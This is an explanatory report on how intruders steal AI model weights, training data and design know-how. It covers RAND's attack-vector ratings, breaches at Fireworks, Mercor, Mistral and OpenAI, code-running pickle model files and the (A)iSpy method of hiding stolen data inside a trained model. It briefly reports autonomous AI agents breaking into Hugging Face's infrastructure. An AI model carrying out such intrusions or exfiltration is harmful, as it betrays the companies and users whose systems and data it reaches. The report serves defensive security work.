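# How Intruders Steal AI Models and Their Data, and What the Theft Makes Possible

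## What there is to steal from an AI system

Model theft is the unauthorized copying of an AI system's files, or of the knowledge its developers used to build it. The main concern is large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished model is a set of computer files that anyone able to read them can copy. Criminal groups, rival companies, foreign intelligence services and disgruntled employees all have reasons to steal one.

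The main targets are the things developers collect or create when they build a model. They gather data, mostly text. They choose an architecture, which specifies what kinds of layers the model has, how large they are and how they connect. Then they train the model, which sets its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that fill this structure. The weights start out random. The training program gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to improve the prediction, repeating this through trillions of words. By the end, the weights hold nearly all of the model's ability, but running the model requires both the weights and the architecture.

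### Where the copies sit

A model's weights exist in many copies at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the five settings in which RAND, an American research organization, says weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment and on-premises deployment. In the training cluster, a large group of linked computers, the training program periodically saves a snapshot of the weights in case a machine fails, so earlier versions of the model accumulate in the attached storage. Researchers load further copies for experiments, and staff may use a model internally before the public can. Inference servers, the computers that answer users, need the full set of weights in memory, and a popular service runs many copies at once. Some customers run a model on their own premises, which puts the weights on machines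 the developer does not control.

Laptops should hold no model weights. Even the second of RAND's five security levels for protecting weights restricts them to servers. But laptops do hold code and design documents, which describe the model's architecture.

Data is more scattered still, and much of it is not what people first think of as training data.

| Data | What it contains | Where copies usually sit |
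|---|---|---|
| Training text and images | Web pages, books, computer code, purchased collections | Bulk storage near the training cluster; the firms that collected or sold the material |
| Fine-tuning sets | Examples of good answers, for further training of a finished model | Research storage, laptops, contractors who write or grade the examples |
| User logs | Users' questions, the files they upload, the model's replies | Databases behind the inference servers; outside support and analytics firms |
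| Stored embeddings | Passages of text turned into lists of numbers | Search databases, sometimes on a supplier's servers |
| Training code | The programs and settings that clean the data and run the training | Code repositories, laptops, code-hosting companies |

A company that wants its chatbot to consult internal documents has a model convert each passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software can find relevant passages by comparing lists. The numbers look like noise to a person, but they carry much of the text's meaning, which is why the search works.

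RAND (2024) treated training data as a lesser concern in its study of how to secure model weights, partly because developers often scrape the data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and so never had exclusive control of it. This reasoning applies to web pages but not to user logs or a hospital's fine-tuning set, which may exist nowhere else. Theft of such data also harms the people in the records, not only the developer.

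### What the files contain

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, so anyone can see the kind of files a thief would have to steal from a developer that keeps its weights secret. A copy on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes (1,560 gigabytes). Almost all of that is the weights, which are split into 96 numbered files, most of them about 17 gigabytes. The weights take up roughly 200 million times as much space as the file that records the architecture's settings, which is 7 kilobytes. The other small files include a few short programs for tasks such as preparing text and images for the model.

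The model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists the main settings: 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers, and 896 "experts", blocks of weights from which the model picks 16 for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model uses only about 104 billion parameters for any one token, but a thief would need the rest too, since the next token may use different experts.

Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 defines the release as the weights, configuration files, documentation, and code for running and training the model. It does not list training data. Someone who downloads the model can run and alter it without seeing the text it was trained on.

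The size of a set of weights follows from a short formula:

**size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by 8. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 1 terabyte at 8 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. The French company Mistral released the weights of a model with that many parameters, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. Storing parameters in fewer bits means rounding them more coarsely, which engineers call quantization. Developers accept some loss of accuracy because the model then needs less memory and costs less to run.

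Kimi K3 uses 4-bit weights, for which the formula gives 1.4 terabytes. The actual files take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, also noted this file size when they appeared. Moonshot probably rounded only part of the model. Hugging Face's *kimi k3*, the page for a miniature test version, lists only the experts' weights as 4-bit, in groups of 32, and each group in this format carries an extra scaling number. At 16 bits throughout, the model would fill 5.6 terabytes. Its successor has the same number of parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

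Companies that keep their weights secret tend to keep the parameter count secret too, so outsiders can only estimate how much data a thief would have to copy. In 2024 RAND put the size of the leading models in the terabytes, based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Why RAND put the weights first

RAND's first argument for concentrating on weights is financial. A rival who wants to reproduce a leading model without stealing it has to pay for the data, the methods and the computing. For GPT-4, the computing would have taken a single graphics processor thousands of years. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only the architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent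 per thousand tokens.

A model's weight files can reveal some of its architecture. Kimi K3's files, for example, use a common format called safetensors, which stores each block of weights with its name and dimensions. An engineer can use these to count the layers and find their widths. The dimensions do not reveal every calculation between the blocks, so a thief would have to guess some details of a design with new kinds of layers. But an intruder who reaches an inference server will usually find the architecture as well as the weights, because the server needs both to run the model.

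RAND's prices date from 2024, and a price per token leaves out the upfront cost of hardware. A model as large as Kimi K3 has to be loaded into the memory of several data-center processors before it can run. Running a model is still far cheaper than creating one. A developer also can't take back a model once it leaks. RAND cited a Meta model that leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model that leaked in early 2024, and considered at least one of them a leading model at the time.

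The rest of RAND's argument concerns what a defender can realistically protect. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it. Terabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed. Many people use the weights, but few need to read them in full, so a company can put them behind an interface that runs the model without revealing them. RAND's ranking therefore reflects both how valuable each asset is and how feasible it is to protect. A security team can use it to decide where effort is likely to help, but it is not quite a ranking of what a thief would most want.

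### Know-how that fits in a conversation

In later RAND work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include new architectures, ways of cleaning data, training methods and tricks for running a finished model faster. The term excludes weights, raw datasets and whatever the field already knows. Better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

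Such knowledge is hard to protect. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who devised it, so securing one of these leaves the others exposed. Some of the most valuable insights are also very short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

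Some attacks matter more for stealing insights than for stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 44 routes of attack, most of which apply equally to weights. Six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing a researcher into talking. A glimpse of a screen can be enough to steal an idea, though it might only help someone who is after the weights take a next step. The 20 specialists whom RAND consulted in 2025 rated human intelligence, meaning spies, bribes and careless talk, as their highest concern. These ratings are expert judgments rather than a count of real thefts.

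Anyone with the machines to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen insight is of little direct use without computing power, data and capable engineers, though a thief who lacks these could still sell it. To a well-equipped laboratory, an insight may be worth more than any single model, because it improves every model the laboratory trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication could have used it to improve each of their own models.

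Which loss is worse depends on the thief. A criminal gang would get more out of the weights, while a rival laboratory might prefer the research notes. A thief who takes only the weights can still infer some of the techniques that produced them.

### Seeing inside a model, and copying it from outside

Whoever holds the weights can also study the model's inner workings. They can follow a calculation from layer to layer and measure exactly how a small change in the input shifts the output. Security researchers call this white-box access. A chatbot's customers have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. An intruder who copies the weights of a closed model gains white-box access. Publishing the weights, as Moonshot did, gives it to everyone.

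Even with only black-box access, outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from its answers and the time it takes to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. They can also copy a model without breaking in, through distillation, which involves asking the model many questions, collecting the answers and training a second model to answer in the same way. Developers commonly use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, use the term model extraction for the hostile version, in which an attacker replicates a proprietary model through a limited number of queries.

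Distillation requires a training run and produces a model with new weights, which imitates the original on the kinds of questions its maker thought to ask but may do worse on others. An intruder who steals the weights gets an exact copy, with every ability the original has, including those nobody has tested yet. Passwords, encryption and network monitoring can stop an intruder, but they don't prevent a paying customer from asking enough questions to distill the model. To detect that, a company has to monitor the questions its customers send.

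An attacker can use an extracted model for some of the same purposes as a stolen one. Wang and Luan note that an extracted model can help an attacker recover training data or construct deceptive inputs, and a stolen model can be used for both as well. RAND included mimicry of the weights alongside theft when it defined the risk.

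## Entry through stolen credentials, exposed services and software flaws

To steal the files themselves, an intruder must get into a computer that stores them or one connected to it. The most direct methods are the ones criminals use against any company. The intruder can log in with someone else's credential (a password, key or token that proves a person or program is allowed in), find a service that doesn't require one, or exploit a flaw in the software. Looking for a forgotten copy can also be easier than attacking the well-guarded original.

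### How experts rated the ways in

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 "attack vectors", or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against digital systems of some kind.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the victim has not yet fixed |
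| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee; using a password left in the open |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the login software or its encryption |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Misconfigured servers; less secure copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; reaching a network cut off from the internet |
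| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planted USB devices; an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through a supplier or borrowed code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes; extortion; planting a job candidate |

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and asked how feasible each attack vector was for five classes of attacker. The first and weakest is one person with some security training, several days and $1,000. The second is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. The third covers ten experienced criminals with several months and $1 million, and insiders, who have less money and skill but already have access. The fourth is an ordinary operation by a leading state, with 100 people, a year and $10 million. The fifth is a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states, with 1,000 people, several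 years and $1 billion.

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds another 20, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. The direct routes scored as follows:

| Route | Amateur | Professional | Crime group or insider | State | State, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking people (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
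| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Misconfigured systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flaws with a fix available | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws without a full fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding one unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A ready stock of unknown flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

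These scores apply to a single attempt against an average technology company with only basic security, so attempts against a well-defended developer should succeed less often. An attempt counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't steal them. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with the number of attempts. If ten independent attempts each had a 20 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so each score is what Nevo and colleagues call a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a strict average.

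The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and about what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed much more about what states can do, and about physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and spying. Their answers varied especially on side channels, which are unintended clues such as a computer's power draw, and on attackers' ready stock of software flaws that defenders don't know about. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about the AI-specific vectors, and that insiders are a significant risk.

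Nine of the 38 vectors, including side channels and armed break-ins, score 1 for everyone except states. (The study's text gives the number as eight, but its table has nine.) None of the nine is a direct route. Every route in the table above scores at least 2 for a criminal group, so a developer can't assume that only a foreign intelligence service would use these routes.

The scores are from 2024 and measure attackers by staff and money, so they may already understate what a small group can do. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's production infrastructure and reached internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models.

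### Stolen and exposed credentials

Some intruders trick an employee into handing over a password. Others find a key left somewhere insecure, such as in program code, a support email or a chatbot conversation. Because the credential is genuine, the login looks normal, and software meant to detect break-ins may miss it.

How much an intruder gains depends on which credential they steal. A customer's key to a chatbot service gives only black-box access, while a key to the developer's storage may let them copy the weights.

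Many criminals settle for stealing a customer's key. Google's security teams have described a wave of "LLMjacking", in which thieves resell stolen access to language models and leave the victim to pay for it. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access.

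### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. On October 6 it discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. The intruder had read the settings of evaluation jobs, which test a model's performance, in a limited number of customer accounts. Those settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or traffic (David 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*).

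Fireworks revised this account on November 9, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intruder had also reached account and billing information. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the notice as saying that, for a limited set of accounts, the intruder also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". David describes the last item as incomplete model weights, which could mean models that had not finished training or only parts of the files. A half-trained model can already run, but a fraction of a finished model's files is usually of little use. Fireworks has not disclosed how the intruder got the internal credentials.

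The second breach came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on October 23. The next day the intruder used the provider "to reach Fireworks development machines and then run an unauthorized workload", according to Fireworks, as quoted by Greig. This exposed datasets, invoices and other AI-related data. In a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, a person familiar with the matter said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks linked the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group but did not attribute the second to anyone.

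Fireworks held keys to some of its customers' systems as well as their data, so the damage spread:

- Cursor, which makes a tool for writing code with AI, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area with records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company says that the attacker copied records from this area and found credentials in a few of them. These led to some of the outside software services Cursor uses, and from there to archived source code and support emails. The attacker later planted a malicious extension in the company's marketplace.
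- Uber said that an attacker used a vendor's valid credentials on October 7 to read driver's license data. Its alerts never went off, as David notes. Uber cut the vendor's data connections on October 9, when it heard about the problem.
- Notion, which sells software for notes and documents, heard from Fireworks on November 2 and at first found only synthetic test data in the exposed files. A week later it was contacting customers, because the files also included transcripts of chats with its AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) puts the share of affected workspaces below 1 percent.

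All three companies trace their incidents to Fireworks, but none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion lay behind them.

Fireworks revoked and replaced the affected credentials, removed excess privileges and isolated the affected systems, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews. It also temporarily stopped customers of some services from uploading and downloading datasets themselves. Cursor replaced all credentials used on its internal systems, began scanning its code for secrets left in it, and restricted where its suppliers' credentials can be used from.

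That last restriction, accepting a key only from the supplier's own network, is one of the better defenses against a stolen key because a thief can't use the key from elsewhere. It helps much less when an intruder is already running programs on the supplier's machines, as happened in the second Fireworks breach. The customer then has to limit what the key can reach and how much data is there, for example by not giving a supplier that needs this month's records a key to last year's.

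### Services that never ask for a password

Some intruders need only the address of a company's container registry, the store from which its servers fetch software, to get in. Companies often ship software in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. If the program is an AI service, the container may include the model.

In *Silent Sabotage*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the public internet and found 8,817 registries that were meant to be private but that anyone could open without logging in. They examined 3,579 registries closely and found 1,453 different AI models, some of them from companies that sell face recognition and traffic surveillance to cities. Almost half of the models were in ONNX, a common format that stores a model's architecture and weights together in one readable file.

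About 70 percent of the open registries also appeared to accept uploads, so an intruder could have replaced a model with an altered one. Oliveira and Fiser inferred this from the servers' responses without uploading anything. Another researcher managed to upload harmless files to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries.

Nobody has shown that thieves took these models. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, classes the case as an exercise, according to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack*. PromptRiskDB dates the case to September 2023, but the count must be later, because Trend Micro has described the total as double the number it saw in 2023. Oliveira and Fiser recommend mostly routine measures: requiring a login even for test systems, blocking access from the public internet, and storing models encrypted and separate from the containers.

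Other AI software is also exposed to the internet. *Trend Micro Research Discovers Thousands Of Exposed AI Servers*, a press release from July 2025, lists more than 10,000 servers with no password that run Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machines. It also lists 2,000 servers for the database Redis and more than 200 for ChromaDB, which stores embeddings. An open ChromaDB server can expose a company's documents even if it hosts no model.

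Later counts of Ollama servers are higher. FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites research that confirmed over 113,000 between September and December 2025. Not every visible server is open, though. In a separate test of about 5,200 Ollama servers, 31 percent answered a question without requiring a login.

Even an open Ollama server is often a poor target for someone who wants to steal weights, since most people use the program to run models that are already public. The intruder gets free computing power and perhaps a private fine-tuned version. The researchers whom FoxxeLabs cites also found that 518 models on exposed servers were wrappers around models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A stranger could presumably use those at the owner's expense, but would not get access to the weights.

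Criminals have exploited Ray, a program that spreads AI work across a cluster of computers. By default, Ray ran any job sent to it without requiring a password. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, did not consider this a flaw because it had designed the program for use inside a protected network. Many users put it on the open internet anyway. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over exposed clusters for seven months. They mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but the clusters also held models, datasets, database passwords and tokens for other AI services. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign.

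In RAND's table, extra resources help attackers least with misconfiguration, where a criminal group and the strongest state both score 3. A likely reason is that attackers can find such mistakes but can't create them. A company can find them first by regularly scanning its own addresses from outside its network.

### Flaws in the software that trains and serves models

A software flaw can let an intruder in without a credential, even when the owner has set everything up properly. The worst flaws let a stranger run their own code on the server. On an inference server, that code may be able to read the model's weights and architecture from memory or disk.

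Researchers have found security flaws in much of the software that AI companies rely on, but most known cases are demonstrations rather than attacks. In August 2025 the security company Wiz described a chain of three flaws in Triton, a program from the chipmaker NVIDIA that runs models on servers. Together they let an outsider without a login take control of the server, which could have exposed its models. NVIDIA released a fix, and there were no reports of attacks at the time.

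At Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for finding new flaws, researchers broke into Redis through an outdated component and exploited the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. Cybersecurity Asia recommends checking inputs and monitoring containers while they run.

A fix helps only if users install it. Ollama fixed a serious flaw in version 0.17.1 without labeling the change as a security update. Researchers asked for a public identifier for the flaw on March 2, 2026, and did not get one until April 28. Until then, a company that relied on the public lists to decide what to update would not have known that this update was urgent. Even without a security notice, attackers can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program to find what changed.

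RAND's scores suggest that updating software promptly helps against amateurs. An amateur scores 3 for attacking software that the owner has not updated but only 1 for finding an unknown flaw. A criminal group scores 4 for both, so updates alone won't stop it. A developer also needs to keep the software that serves its models off the public internet where possible, and to put a separate login in front of it otherwise. Trend Micro (2025) adds that companies should keep an inventory of every software component, including those written by others, because they can't update components they don't know about.

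The number of recorded software flaws grew fast in 2026, partly because AI has become good at finding them. Attackers exploit only a small share, but security teams still have to decide which ones to fix first.

### Forgotten copies

Even if a developer guards its main store of weights well, an intruder can steal them from a researcher's old experiment or a test server. The intruder usually starts with limited access, such as an ordinary employee's account, and looks for places with weaker protection, which may hold a complete copy of the model.

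The experts gave criminal groups a 3 on this route and states a 5. Nevo and colleagues don't explain the gap, but searching a large organization for stray copies takes time, and states can be patient.

Several of the cases above involved material that had ended up outside the best-protected systems. Cursor's exposed records were for historical analysis, and the source code the attacker reached was archived. The second Fireworks breach hit development machines at an outside provider. The open registries held models inside packages that their owners may have thought of as ordinary software.

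Nevo and colleagues recommend gathering all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Both are among the study's urgent priorities for AI companies. Researchers can then no longer load a copy wherever it is convenient. The company also has to find and delete old copies, which can be scattered across many backups and training snapshots.

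### Weights that have already escaped

Few known leaks of model weights began with a break-in. The clearest case of one that did is the leak from NovelAI, an American company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. In October 2022 intruders got into its code repositories, and its source code and the weights of its image models were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. The models were based on Stable Diffusion, which was already public. Each took up only a few gigabytes, hundreds of times less than Kimi K3, so an ordinary home connection could transfer them.

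The two better-known leaks were breaches of trust. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both developers had handed over the weights themselves, so the relevant control was deciding who got a copy. Stronger passwords or faster updates on their own servers would not have helped.

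In a later case, criminals obtained incomplete weights belonging to customers of Fireworks, a hosting company. Fireworks has not said whose weights they were or how capable the models might be. The theft shows that criminals who were apparently after access to resell can end up with weights as well.

This record probably understates how often theft happens. The NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody posted the files, and a state or rival company would have good reason to keep stolen files secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to Nevo and colleagues said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

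## Entry through infected packages, model files and datasets

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker hides a program in something the victim trusts and already plans to download, such as a code library or a model. When an engineer installs or opens it, the hidden program runs with the engineer's access. This can happen even if the company guards its passwords and fixes its software promptly.

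AI developers write much of their software in Python and download ready-made parts for it, called packages, from PyPI, a public repository where anyone can publish. npm is a similar repository for JavaScript, the main language of websites. Most packages need other packages, which the installer downloads automatically, so a team can end up running code that nobody on it chose.

Training software also accepts code from outsiders by design. It has to work on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and others, and *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single program can support them all. Outside companies therefore supply extensions, which often work directly on the model's numbers in memory because copying them to a protected area first would slow training.

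### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code on the computer that opens them. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. PyTorch, a widely used program for training models, long used pickle to save weights.

A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding saved data, and Python follows them when someone loads the file. One kind of instruction makes Python find a function by name and run it. Legitimate files use this to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can name a function that starts another program, so that just loading the model gives the attacker a foothold on the user's computer. The file can also contain working weights, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

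Safetensors, the format of Kimi K3's weight files, has no instruction for running a function, so an attacker can't simply write one into the file. Each file begins with a short table describing the blocks of weights and where to find them, and the rest is numbers. The loading program reads the table and copies the numbers into memory. An attacker could still look for a flaw in the loading program.

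This protects only the weights. A model may come with short programs, as Kimi K3 does, and some tools run them if the user agrees. Some datasets also come with a program for loading them, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a malicious dataset.

Scanners catch some malicious pickle files, typically by searching their instructions for functions known to be dangerous. An attacker can evade a scanner by using a function missing from its list, or by damaging the file in a way that disrupts the scanner but not Python. Rahaman and colleagues cite the security company JFrog, which in 2025 described three previously unknown flaws in PickleScan, one such scanner. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a pickle file is safe. Developers get better protection by accepting only safetensors files, or by converting pickle files on an isolated machine that holds nothing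 worth stealing. Recent versions of PyTorch also block functions outside a short approved list by default.

### From a security scanner to a supplier of training data

In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, and then LiteLLM, a free package that lets an application use models from many AI companies through a single interface. LiteLLM's automated release system ran Trivy on its code. Willison (2026) thought the attackers had probably used Trivy to steal LiteLLM's PyPI credentials, which allowed them to publish new versions of the package directly. LiteLLM's developers also suspected Trivy.

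According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the infected versions appeared on March 24 at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked them about 40 minutes later. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives the date as March 27, which is the "last updated" date at the top of LiteLLM's notice.

The attackers published two versions containing malware that searched the victim's computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, adds that the malware could spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers. While users were trying to warn each other, the project owner's account closed the public report and hundreds of bots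 flooded it with spam. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the account.

An infected version of LiteLLM could reach many users in forty minutes. Developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to figures from the security company Snyk cited in the Fortune report *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Many of these downloads are automatic. LiteLLM warned that people could have received an infected version without asking for it if another package they used depended on LiteLLM.

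One of the victims was Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It said that it had contained the incident and that outside investigators were looking into it. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security incidents, counted this as the first official admission by a victim of the campaign.

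Claims about what the intruders took come from Lapsus$, an extortion gang, which said it had up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. That would be about two and a half times the size of Kimi K3's files. The SANS center puts the source code at 939 gigabytes. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the gang claimed only hundreds of gigabytes, so the gang's figure may have changed or the reports may have counted different things.

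Lapsus$ also posted samples, including what looked like internal messages and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that the gang had some real data, but they don't show how much. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims. It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since investigators attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP. Researchers at Wiz said the two groups had recently begun to work together.

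Unconfirmed reports said the stolen material included some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, says that Meta stopped working with Mercor. If the reports are right, a rival could learn what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model without breaking into the laboratory, because the laboratory has already given that information to a supplier.

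### From TanStack to Mistral and OpenAI

TeamPCP's next large attack went through TanStack, a collection of free JavaScript packages for building user interfaces. On May 11, 2026, the attackers published 84 infected versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

They did this without stealing an npm password. TanStack kept its code on GitHub, a code-sharing website whose machines automatically tested and published it. One of TanStack's automated jobs handled outsiders' proposed code changes unsafely, which let the attackers plant files in a cache that later jobs reuse. When a genuine release job loaded those files, the attackers' code read a temporary publishing token from the machine's memory, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of TanStack's own account.

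The malware was a worm, meaning it spread by itself. It searched each infected machine for credentials, some of which let it publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. This is how it infected Mistral's packages, which customers install to connect their software to Mistral's models.

In its advisory, Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one developer's device and reported "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". The infected npm packages didn't work because they tried to run a missing file, but on Linux computers the PyPI version started collecting credentials as soon as a program loaded it.

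TeamPCP made much larger claims. It offered to sell what it said were about 450 of Mistral's code repositories, some 5 gigabytes, for a negotiable $25,000, and threatened to publish them if they didn't sell. It said the code covered training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted that no public evidence confirmed the files were real.

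Mistral then admitted somewhat more than its advisory had suggested. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the company confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said the affected data was not part of its core repositories. It also said they had not reached its hosted services, the user data it manages, or its research and testing environments. These statements could be true even if the attackers stole many less important repositories, but they are hard to reconcile with TeamPCP's description of the code as central to training and running Mistral's models.

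The dispute resumed on September 17, when someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. The company denied any intrusion, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported the next day in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*. The code on sale looked much like the material from May, according to Amir (2026) in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*. If it was the same material, Mistral could truthfully deny a new breach while the old files were still circulating.

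Even if TeamPCP's figures are right, the files can't have included a large model. At 4 bits per parameter, 5 gigabytes would hold at most 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the number in Mistral Large 4. That model's weights are already public, and when a company publishes its weights, the code that prepares data and trains models may be worth more to a rival than the weights.

OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices and used their access to enter a limited number of internal code repositories. The attackers took some credentials, but OpenAI found no evidence that they took other code or reached user data, production systems or intellectual property.

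The affected repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps so that computers can tell real apps from fakes. A thief with those certificates could try to pass off malware as a genuine OpenAI app. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had done so, but it replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by June 12.

Neither company reported losing secret weights. The malware reached employees' devices and code repositories, which rarely hold weights. To reach weights, an intruder would have to use the stolen credentials to enter other systems, and both companies said they had found no such intrusion into their main systems. These accounts are based on the companies' own investigations, although OpenAI also hired an outside firm.

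Stolen credentials can also give intruders access to other systems. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the software company's incident was limited to its GitHub environment. In September, the security company CrowdSec reported that someone had used a token linked to the TanStack attack to copy about 170 of CrowdSec's private repositories through a former employee's account (The Hacker News, *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub*, 2026).

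On August 26, Australian police arrested two alleged leading members of TeamPCP, men aged 21 and 23. The police say the group compromised more than a thousand organizations and stole the credentials of over half a million users (Mon Guide Finance, *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP*, 2026).

### Hiding the training recipe inside the model

*(A)iSpy*, published in July 2026, demonstrates that compromised training software can hide stolen information in the model itself. When the victim releases the model, the thief gets the information without malware having to send it to an unfamiliar web address, which can set off an alarm.

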